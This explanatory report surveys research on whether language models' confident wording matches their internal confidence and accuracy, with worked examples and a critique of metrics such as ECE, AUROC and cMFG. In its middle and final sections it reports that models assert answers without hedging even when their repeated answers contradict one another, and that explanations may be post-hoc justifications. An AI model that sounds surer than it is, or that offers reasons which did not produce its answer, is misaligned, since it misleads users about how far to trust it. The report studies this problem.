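# Confident tone and calibrated confidence in language models' explanations

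## What is the difference between being confident and sounding confident?

A large language model is a program that generates text, such as the ones behind chatbots and assistants. When someone asks it a question, it usually gives reasons along with its answer. These reasons are called a rationale, whether the model writes them before or after the answer. The tone of a rationale suggests to a reader how sure the answer is, through words like "perhaps" and "clearly" or a flat statement with neither. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied whether models that sound sure are right more often, and whether the tone of an explanation matches anything measurable about the model. Part of the vocabulary comes from weather forecasting, where people worked out decades ago how to check whether a stated chance of rain is reliable.

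Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan and the model answers Almaty. That is wrong. The government moved from Almaty to Astana in 1997. The model could word the mistake in several ways:

- "I think it may be Almaty, though I'm not certain. Almaty is the largest city, and the government sat there when the country became independent in 1991."
- "It is Almaty. Almaty is the largest city, and the government sat there when the country became independent in 1991."
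- "It is definitely Almaty, without any doubt. Almaty is the largest city, and the government sat there when the country became independent in 1991."

Each version gives the same two reasons, and both are true. The versions differ only in their epistemic markers, the words that signal certainty. "I think" and "may" are hedges, which lower the expressed certainty, and "definitely" is a booster, which raises it. The middle version has no markers.

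Five quantities are in play here. One is simply whether the answer is right, and Almaty is wrong however the model words it.

Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its own report. One measure is agreement among repeated answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. If the original answer is Almaty, and 11 of the 20 are also Almaty and 9 are Astana, intrinsic confidence in Almaty is 0.55. Another measure is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer over the alternatives. Neither measure is the same as the true uncertainty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, note that these probabilities are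 imperfect and use them only as one signal to compare with others.

Stated confidence is a number that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%".

Tone is how certain the wording sounds, apart from any numerical confidence stated. Yona and colleagues measure it with a score from 0 to 1 called decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give to a claim being true, based only on the response. Each claim gets its own score, so one reply can contain several tones. In their example, a reply flatly calls Barack Obama an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The claim about his birth is much less decisive than the one about his profession.

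Perceived confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right after reading the whole explanation. It depends on tone, but also on the reasons given, the length and what the reader already knows. For example, a reader from Kazakhstan will see no chance that Almaty is the country's capital, however emphatic the wording.

With some invented figures for a reader who does not know the answer, the three versions might look like this:

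| Version | Right? | Intrinsic confidence | Stated confidence | Tone | Perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | No | 0.55 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Plain | No | 0.55 | 80% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Emphatic | No | 0.55 | 80% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

If a wrong answer counts as zero, the five values in each row are all different. This reader finds "without any doubt" slightly suspicious, so perceived confidence drops even though the tone is more confident. Changing the wording affects only the last two columns.

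A model can also express too little confidence. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates its method with an example in which GPT-3 is asked for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4. GPT-3 correctly answered 3 but rated its confidence only "Medium". Too much confidence is more worrying. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case in which a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to option C, a person who reads its explanation assigns 0.95 to C, and the correct option is A.

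Researchers often blur these terms. Zhang and colleagues use "linguistic confidence" for a score from 0 to 10 that the model reports on request, which this report calls stated confidence. Other researchers use a single term for both "I am 90% sure" and "I might be mistaken". Much of the evidence concerns numerical confidence, and those findings don't necessarily apply to tone.

### Calibration and discrimination

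Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of being right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about seven in ten of those days. People can learn to do this. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described American programmes in which forecasters assigned probabilities to rain and daily temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can do so reliably (meteorologists call calibration "reliability").

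A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns from the forecast when to take an umbrella. The forecasts lack discrimination, which means giving higher chances of rain to the days when it rains than to the days when it doesn't. A forecaster who announces 60 per cent before every wet day and 50 per cent before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Listeners can learn to read 60 as "rain" and 50 as "dry", whereas no relabelling of a constant 30 would help them tell wet days from dry ones.

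A language model can be well calibrated overall even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. They also simulated a model with nearly perfect calibration that got a quarter of its answers wrong, and whose right and wrong answers often had similar confidence scores. Reducing its errors to 5 per cent by withholding the least confident answers would have meant withholding 52 per cent of its correct answers as well. Similarly, an assistant that opens every answer with "I think" may express the right level of confidence on average, but the phrase doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

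Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the world, but one can also compare it with the speaker's own judgement. The online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes a distinction that the meteorologist Allan Murphy drew in 1993 between a forecast's consistency and its quality. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's best judgement, and quality is how well it matches what happened. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent but announces 20, so that people don't get caught in the rain, is not consistent. One who misreads the charts, concludes that rain is nearly certain and says so is fully consistent, but the forecast is poor.

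A faithful tone matches the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the model answers Almaty in 11 tries out of 20, the hedged version has a roughly faithful tone and the plain one does not. If it answers Almaty in all 20, the plain version is faithful even though the answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that a faithful tone is therefore more attainable than error-free answers, because it only requires the model's tone to match its own confidence and does not require the model to tell truth from falsehood.

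Good calibration does not guarantee a faithful tone either. Lin and colleagues note that a model could become calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, and its expressions of doubt would then match how often its answers are right without reflecting its own state.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

People also ask whether an explanation is reliable, and they may have any of three things in mind.

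They may mean that the answer is correct or that the reasons support it. In the Almaty case the reasons are true but give the answer little support, because many capitals are not the largest city in their country, and where a government sat in 1991 does not establish where it sits today. An answer can also be correct when the reason given for it is false, as in "Astana, because it is the largest city". Yona and colleagues make a related complaint about tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as search), which often give full marks to a system that reaches the right result by luck despite bad reasoning.

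Or they may mean that the explanation has causal faithfulness, which means that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Perhaps the model wrote "Almaty" because that name often appears next to "Kazakhstan" in text, and then added the remarks about size and history as a plausible justification. Readers can't tell from the explanation whether this happened. In their multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues recorded the model's most likely option and then prompted the model again to explain it. The explanation that people read therefore played no part in choosing the answer. It might still have described the real grounds for the choice, but nothing in the procedure ensured that it did.

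Faithful tone concerns how strongly a model words a claim, while causal faithfulness concerns which reasons it gives. A model could report exactly what determined its answer and still sound far too sure of it, or hedge to the right degree while offering reasons that had no influence on the answer.

### How developers make models, and what models hold about their own correctness

None of the training stages outlined here requires a language model's tone to match its intrinsic confidence. First, the model adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well how passages from an enormous body of text continue. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and most measures of intrinsic confidence are based on these probabilities. Developers then tune the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second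 model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This training has contributed much to reasoning models, which write out a long rationale called a reasoning trace before they commit to an answer.

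Two studies from 2022, on models that are now old, showed that models hold some information about when they are likely to be wrong. This makes a mismatch between how confident they sound and how confident they are more surprising than it would be if they had no such information.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. The researchers also had models answer open questions and then judge whether each answer was true or false. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer more than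 a 50 per cent chance of being true, the answer was correct far more often than its answers were overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, these self-assessments were poorly calibrated and stayed around 50 per cent.

They also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, the largest model was given pairs of new trivia questions, one that it could usually answer and one that it couldn't, and it ranked the answerable one higher about 86 per cent of the time. On a task of completing passages from stories, the figure was 61 per cent, where chance would give 50. So the model had information about whether it would answer correctly, but its ability to use that information carried over unevenly to new material.

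In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues ran a short experiment on models tuned on human preferences. The models' probabilities looked badly calibrated, but changing the temperature, a single setting that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities together, largely fixed the problem on three different tests. At least in those models, the distorted probabilities still carried information about how likely the models were to be right. The researchers cautioned that heavier training of this kind might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

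Researchers read these probabilities out from the model. Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could put such information into its own text. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to its actual success rate on that type of question. They then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence missed the true success rate by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for a fixed guess carried over from the training questions. On multiplication and division, it missed by 19 points and the fixed guess by under 9, but the fixed guess had an advantage there because those questions were about as hard for GPT-3 as the training ones. The researchers called GPT-3 "moderately calibrated", which seems fair. It is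 unlikely to have succeeded by copying people, because what it found hard in arithmetic differs so much from what people find hard.

Neither study measured tone, but together they make it difficult to attribute a confident tone to missing information alone. In 2024 Yona and colleagues found models answering without hedging even when their repeated answers contradicted one another, and *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes similarly assertive wording where internal certainty was low. In such cases, the wording leaves out a signal of doubt that exists. A model that wrongly answers Almaty twenty times out of twenty is different, because repeating the question reveals no doubt that its tone could convey. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only giving models more knowledge will remove them.

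## How are tone and confidence measured and compared?

To show that a model sounds surer than it is, researchers need to measure how sure it sounds, measure how sure it is, and compare the two. Each step can be done in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same answers. Tone is the hardest to measure because it depends on how readers interpret the words.

### Measuring tone

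The easiest way to measure confident tone is to count words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts posted on Reddit, then asked again about altered versions of the same conflicts. They scored each explanation by counting confidence markers such as "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", subtracting the number of uncertainty markers such as "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly", and expressing the result per 100 words. Counting words was practical even though the altered conflicts alone produced more than 129,000 judgments.

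With only those eight words, the emphatic Almaty answer would score 4.2, for one "definitely" in 24 words. The plain and hedged answers would both score 0, because "I think", "may" and "not certain" are not among the eight. Adding "certain" to the confidence markers would wrongly raise the hedged answer's score, because "not certain" would count as confident. "Not clearly" would be miscounted in the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept only markers that worked reliably in their material and added rules for matching them, which should prevent some of these errors.

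Rules for negation don't settle a marker's scope, meaning which claim it applies to. In one example from Yona and colleagues, "likely" applies to the claim that a radio show airs on several stations in Alabama, but the answer then names one station without a hedge. The user had asked for the station, so the hedge is on the wrong claim. In another example, "not certain" applies to which of several songs the user means, so it expresses doubt about the question, while the answer names the producer of one song without a hedge.

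Some words look like uncertainty markers but don't express a model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) includes an example in which GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae. The language model used to extract markers picked out "often", although the word describes the oceans and not how sure GPT-5 was. The extraction agreed closely with hand annotation on 300 samples (97 per cent of the markers it found were right, and it missed none), so the difficulty is partly in deciding what people should count as a marker.

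A plain assertion has no markers and scores 0 on a word list, the same as an explanation with one "clearly" and one "perhaps", though most readers would take the plain assertion as much more certain. Word lists also don't measure length or detail. A long rationale full of dates and names can sound authoritative without boosters, and a model can show doubt without hedges by offering two alternatives or by saying "the 1960s" instead of "1961". Word lists are more reliable for comparing two explanations by the same model of nearly the same case, which is how van Nuenen and Sachdeva used theirs, because whatever the list misses in the model's usual style, it probably misses in both.

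An alternative is to ask people what probability they attach to common phrases, as Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider did in a 2023 survey. Several later studies have checked their measures against his results. The table lists some of the phrases, with the mean scores that a language model gave to sentences containing them in Liu and Cohan's study.

| Phrase | Language model's mean score | Median human reading | Middle half of readers |
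|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Improbable | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05–0.22 |
| Probably not | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 |
| About even | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |
| Likely | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Very good chance | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Almost certain | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |

Readers agree on how much confidence "about even" expresses but disagree on "we believe", which a quarter of them put at 0.65 or lower and another quarter at 0.85 or higher. If a model's intrinsic confidence is 0.70, whether "we believe" overstates it therefore depends on the reader. For this reason, Liu and Cohan thought it unreliable to check tone scores against their own readings and used averages over many people instead.

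Low scores in the table can come from confident statements, so a decisiveness score is only meaningful if we know which claim it applies to. Someone who says "it is highly unlikely that Almaty is the capital" sounds quite sure, but the phrase scores 0.05 for the claim that Almaty is the capital. It would score around 0.95 for the claim that Almaty is not the capital.

People are too slow and expensive to rate thousands of answers, so most recent work uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. Yona and colleagues gave Gemini Ultra a question, an answer and some worked examples, and had it extract the claim and score its decisiveness. For longer answers, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) prompts Gemini 2.0 Flash twice, first to list the claims and then to score each one. Because the judge reads whole sentences, it can in principle interpret phrases like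 "not clearly", combine several markers, match each hedge to the right claim, and give a plain assertion a score near 1.

It is less certain how well judges do this in practice. Yona and colleagues inserted hedges into 100 model answers and found that the judge's average score for each phrase generally agreed with the survey. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 answers but correlated the individual scores with the survey averages (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match, and 0 no linear relation). The correlation was 0.210 with the original scoring setup and 0.665 with their own. The two tests are compatible because averaging over many answers hides the scatter in individual scores, but measuring the tone of one particular claim requires an accurate individual score.

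Even at 0.665, the judge accounts for less than half of the variation in the human averages. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues tried seven judges with several prompts and kept the combination that did best on these tests. The same setup reached 0.680 on 800 longer texts with human ratings from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. When Liu and Cohan repeated that test in 2026, newer judges did no better, with GPT-5 reaching 0.554 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.617.

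Every answer in the 300-answer test contained a hedge, so the test provides little evidence about plain assertions. It also did not vary length or detail while keeping the hedge fixed. LLM judges have biases too, some of which could affect how they score tone.

Sentences with several markers are hard to score even with a judge. Liu and Cohan wanted to link each marker to the model's own confidence when using it, rather than to how people read it, so they told models to use at most one marker per sentence and discarded sentences with more. Three models tested without this instruction still averaged not much more than one marker per sentence, so the restriction probably has little effect on short answers. But it removes sentences like "I'm fairly sure, though I could be wrong", whose overall tone is the hardest to score.

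### Measuring intrinsic confidence

When the possible answers are fixed, the simplest measure is the probability of the chosen one. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next fragment, or token, a raw score called a logit. Zhang and colleagues take the logits $z$ of the answer options and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

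Suppose the options are Almaty, with a logit of 2.2, and Astana, with 2.0. The probability of Almaty is then $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 0.55. This probability is relative to Astana only, so the two probabilities would add up to 1 even if neither city were the capital.

This method is harder to apply to open answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to get lower values. The probability of one answer is also split among its different wordings, such as "Almaty", "It's Almaty" and "The capital is Almaty". The method also needs access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

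A second approach is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model gives to the word "True" rather than use the text it would write. Kadavath and colleagues used this for open-ended questions. The method produces one number for an answer, however the answer is worded. But when asked this question, a model may lean towards "True" or hover around 50 per cent, as theirs did without worked examples, for reasons unrelated to the answer.

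Agreement among repeated answers requires only the model's text. For a claim $A$ and the corresponding claims $A_1, \ldots, A_k$ in $k$ further answers, Yona and colleagues define

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two claims contradict each other and 0 if they don't. This gives the 0.55 for Almaty from the earlier example. The formula counts contradictions, not mere differences, so that "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" agree about where Barack Obama was born.

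Longer answers don't all contain the same claims, so Liu and colleagues instead ask a judge whether each further answer supports the claim. A "yes" counts as agreement, a "no" as disagreement and anything else as half an agreement. This test is stricter. Suppose 4 of 20 further answers mention a correct detail and the other 16 omit it. The first formula gives the detail a confidence of 1.0 because no answer contradicts it. The second gives 0.2 if the judge answers "no" for the answers that omit it, and 0.6 if the judge gives no verdict on them. A plainly worded detail would then look overconfident just because the model doesn't always mention it.

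Agreement also depends on how the model generates the further answers. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common and so lowers agreement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4, and Liu and colleagues used 1.0. Liu and colleagues also report using beam search, which looks for the 20 most probable texts instead of drawing texts at random. If a model gives Almaty a probability of 0.9 and Astana 0.1, random sampling yields about two Astanas in 20 answers. With beam search, the number of Astanas depends on how many different wordings of each answer make the top 20, so the resulting fraction isn't really an estimate of how often the model would repeat itself.

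Researchers can also summarise the whole spread of answers with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 of the conflicts 15 times, choosing among five verdicts, and computed

$$-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the 15 judgments that gave verdict $k$. The result runs from 0 to 1. One dissenting verdict in 15 gives 0.15, close to the average of 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. Moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, so nobody could check confidence against accuracy here, but repetition still gives a measure of how settled a model's verdict is.

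Semantic entropy extends this to open answers. Zhang and colleagues sample five responses to a prompt. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups responses that mean the same thing. Each group's probability is the sum of its responses' probabilities, and the entropy across groups measures the uncertainty. If Almaty has a probability of 0.55 and Astana 0.45, the entropy is 0.69, nearly the maximum for two groups. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.20. Unlike agreement, semantic entropy describes the question as a whole, not one answer, so it is the same whether the model answers Almaty or Astana.

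Zhang and colleagues print the formula for this as $-|C|^{-1}\sum_i \log p(C_i)$, where $C$ is the set of groups. Read literally, the formula counts each group once, however common it is. The 0.95 to 0.05 split then scores 1.52 and the roughly even split scores 0.70, although the even split should score higher. They presumably intend an average over sampled responses, in which a common group counts more often, but anyone reusing the formula should check this.

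None of these methods recovers a true degree of belief, and it isn't obvious that a model has a single one to recover. A model that learned from texts full of a conspiracy theory may repeat the same falsehood 20 times out of 20, and its token probabilities and semantic entropy will indicate the same high confidence. The numbers also change with the temperature, the list of options and the wording of the follow-up question, and no setting is the correct one.

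The choice of measure can also influence the conclusion. Liu and colleagues tried other measures of intrinsic confidence, found that they matched decisiveness poorly, and left them out of the main experiments. That choice favours the models, so any remaining mismatch between tone and confidence is hard to attribute to the confidence measure.

Judges are good at counting agreement. Yona and colleagues compared confidence scores based on their judge's decisions with scores based on their own labels for 100 examples, and found a correlation of 0.97. In Liu and Cohan's check of 300 examples, the judge agreed with people 98 per cent of the time. The figure for decisiveness is only about 0.67, so most of the random error in comparisons between tone and confidence seems to come from measuring tone.

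### Comparing confidence with correctness

In a hypothetical example, a model answers ten questions, five easy and five hard. It gets all the easy ones and two of the hard ones right. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.95 on each easy question and 0.45 on each hard one. Three speakers pass on these answers in different tones. Speaker A always sounds 0.9 sure. Speaker B sounds 0.9 sure on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones. Speaker C always sounds 0.7 sure.

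| Speaker | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Mean faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

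$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. All of A's answers fall in one bin, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so its ECE is 0.20. B's confidence is 0.1 too low on the easy questions (0.9 against an accuracy of 1.0) and 0.1 too high on the hard ones (0.5 against 0.4), so its ECE is 0.10. C's confidence is always 0.7 and it is right 70 per cent of the time, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score. But C's confidence doesn't help a listener tell which answers are more likely to be right, because it is the same on the easy questions as on the hard ones, where C is right only 40 per cent of the time.

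ECE depends on the bins. With a single bin for everything from 0.5 to 1, B's two errors would cancel out and B would also score 0. Liu and colleagues use bins 0.1 wide, which puts B's two levels in separate bins. ECE also ignores the direction of errors, so a speaker who is too cautious can get the same score as one who is too bold.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

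$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Each of A's seven right answers contributes 0.01 and each of the three wrong ones 0.81, for an average of 0.25. C scores 0.21, as would anyone who knew only that 70 per cent of the answers are right and gave that figure every time. A's score is 0.04 higher than C's because of poor calibration (0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between A's confidence and accuracy). B scores 0.13, which is C's 0.21 plus 0.01 for imperfect calibration, minus 0.09 for separating the easy questions from the hard ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a single value doesn't show which of them a speaker is good at.

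AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes. The ten questions give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. For A and C every pair is a tie, so both score 0.50, no better than chance. For B, the five easy right answers sound surer than the three wrong ones in 15 pairs, and the two hard right answers tie with them in 6. Each tie counts as half, so B scores 18 out of 21, or 0.86. B would score the same if it sounded 0.51 sure on the easy questions and 0.50 sure on the hard ones, because only the order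 matters.

Even with B's AUROC of 0.86, a listener who ignores every answer B gives at 0.5 avoids all three errors but also loses two of the seven right answers. In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values for measures of intrinsic confidence on factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They estimate that even at 0.85, cutting a model's errors from 25 to 5 per cent means withholding about 28 per cent of its correct answers, and that this loss falls below 5 per cent only when AUROC reaches 0.95. They recommend plotting the full trade-off between errors avoided and right answers lost, instead of relying on either ECE or AUROC.

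### Comparing tone with intrinsic confidence

To put a number on how faithful a response's tone is, Yona and colleagues average the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence over its $n$ claims and subtract the result from 1:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

where dec is decisiveness. With a confidence of 0.55 in Almaty, the hedged answer (decisiveness 0.50) scores 0.95 and the plain one (0.95) scores 0.60. Among the three speakers, B misses the model's confidence by 0.05 on every question and has a mean faithfulness of 0.95. A is nearly right on the easy questions and 0.45 too high on the hard ones, while C is 0.25 too low on the easy ones and 0.25 too high on the hard ones. Both average 0.75, although listeners would probably mind A's error on the hard questions much more.

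Averaging over claims can hide a serious mismatch. If a response makes four claims whose tone exactly matches the model's confidence and flatly asserts a fifth in which the model's confidence is 0.3, it still scores 0.86.

The subtraction also assumes that the two numbers measure the same thing. Decisiveness concerns whether the claim is true, whereas agreement concerns whether the model would give a compatible answer again. A perfectly faithful "almost certain" therefore reflects the model's consistency, but a reader may well take it to mean that the claim about Kazakhstan is very likely true.

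Averaging $F$ over a whole set of questions creates another problem, because the result depends on how many of them are easy. With nine easy questions and one hard one, speaker A's mean faithfulness rises from 0.75 to 0.91 with no change in how A talks. Yona and colleagues therefore use a confidence-conditioned average called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation):

$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\bigl[\,F \mid \text{conf} = v\,\bigr]$$

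This is the faithfulness expected if every level of confidence $v$ from 0 to 1 were equally common. In practice, they sort responses into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average $F$ within each bin, and then average the bins. Speaker A's responses fall into only two bins, with averages of 0.95 and 0.55, so A scores 0.75 with either mix of questions.

Researchers are generally wrong to take a cMFG of 0.5 to mean that tone and confidence are unrelated, though they usually read it that way. Liu and Cohan, explaining the faithfulness score behind cMFG, describe 0.5 as the baseline for decisiveness that is "completely unrelated" to confidence. Yona and colleagues say that a model gets 0.5 by always answering decisively or by choosing its decisiveness at random. Their claim about always answering decisively is correct.

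Take a speaker who always has the same decisiveness $d$. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between them is

$$\int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

and the score is therefore

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2} = 0.75 - (d - 0.5)^2$$

A speaker who always sounds completely certain scores 0.5. Always sounding 0.9 sure scores 0.59, always sounding 0.7 sure scores 0.71, and always sounding 0.5 sure scores 0.75. All of these tones are unrelated to confidence. Random decisiveness also scores 0.5 only if it is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is two thirds.

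More generally, if tone is unrelated to confidence and has a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the expected score is $0.75 - (m-0.5)^2 - s^2$. A model whose tone averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would get 0.62 by chance. The best-prompt averages that Liu and colleagues report for their 16 models run from 0.50 to 0.62, so those scores alone can't establish that tone and confidence are connected. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after a prompt asks for hedging could mean only that the model hedges more, whether or not it does so where it is less confident.

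The cMFG score can also undervalue an informative tone, because it measures how close tone is to confidence rather than whether the two rise and fall together. Suppose a speaker's tone rises steadily with confidence but never drops below 0.7, so that $d = 0.7 + 0.3v$. A listener used to this speaker could work out the model's confidence perfectly, but the cMFG is 0.65, below the 0.75 of the permanent shrug. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction for stated confidence, measuring whether two signals rise and fall together separately from whether their values are close. They note that two signals can be close even when neither carries much information about individual answers.

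These calculations apply only if every level of confidence counts equally, which depends on the bins. All three studies that use cMFG here describe ten "equally sized" bins, which could mean equal in width or in number of responses. If each bin held a tenth of the responses, averaging the bins would give the ordinary mean, and a model that always sounded certain would score its own mean confidence. The models that Yona and colleagues tested did always sound certain under an ordinary prompt. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, their mean confidence reached about 0.8 but they scored only 0.52 to 0.54, so the bins in that study must be equal in width.

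A model that always sounds certain must score between 0.45 and 0.55 if there are ten bins of equal width and none is empty. Some results in Liu and colleagues' paper fall far outside that range, although they report that mean decisiveness was near 1.0 when models were not asked to express uncertainty. OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored 0.08 on a set of mathematical word problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements. If those answers were also almost all decisive, some bins must have been empty, and the score then depends on how the calculation treats them. A model that always sounds certain and always has a confidence of 0.95 would score 0.95 if the calculation skips empty bins, and just under 0.10 if it counts them as zero.

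The two scores of 0.00 look more like a scoring fault than a reflection of how these models talk. Empty bins don't fully explain them. Responses can't score below zero, so for the average to be zero, every response in the filled bins would have to be as unfaithful as possible, for example completely decisive and contradicted by every repeated answer.

Refusals can also leave bins with few answers. CMFG excludes questions that a model declines to answer, and in Yona and colleagues' tests the share of these rose from 1 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 10 per cent with one that asked for hedging. If models mostly decline when their confidence is low, this removes the cases where tone matters most.

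To make these scores easier to interpret, researchers could randomly shuffle the decisiveness scores among a model's responses and recalculate cMFG. The result would show what score the model's mix of tones would get without any link to confidence, given the same bins and gaps. Also reporting the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, as Liu and colleagues do, helps avoid rewarding a model that always hedges, because a tone that never changes can't correlate with anything.

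## Does the tone of current models track their accuracy or their internal confidence?

In 2024 the tone of leading models tracked neither their accuracy nor their internal confidence, because it hardly varied. Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on factual questions from PopQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries. They left out ambiguous questions so that any doubt would be about the answer, not about what the user meant. With an ordinary prompt, none of the five models hedged, even when their repeated answers to a question contradicted one another. Their cMFG scores, which compare tone with intrinsic confidence, ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that a model would score if it always sounded certain.

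The researchers then tried three other prompts, one of which told the models to be less specific when they were unsure of the details. Scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. The scores could hardly have risen while the models still sounded certain, even if the models would have repeated their vaguer answers every time. The prompt to be less specific may therefore have helped in a way the score can't measure.

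Another prompt included an instruction to hedge when uncertain. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, while GPT-4 reached 0.58 and Gemini Nano stayed at 0.51. The last prompt added four worked examples, two with confident answers and two with hedged ones. This raised GPT-4's score on PopQA to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's back to 0.53.

Even the 0.70 doesn't require any link between tone and confidence, since a model that always sounded 70 per cent sure would score 0.71. When Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, they found a weak relation. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and flatly asserted others they often contradicted.

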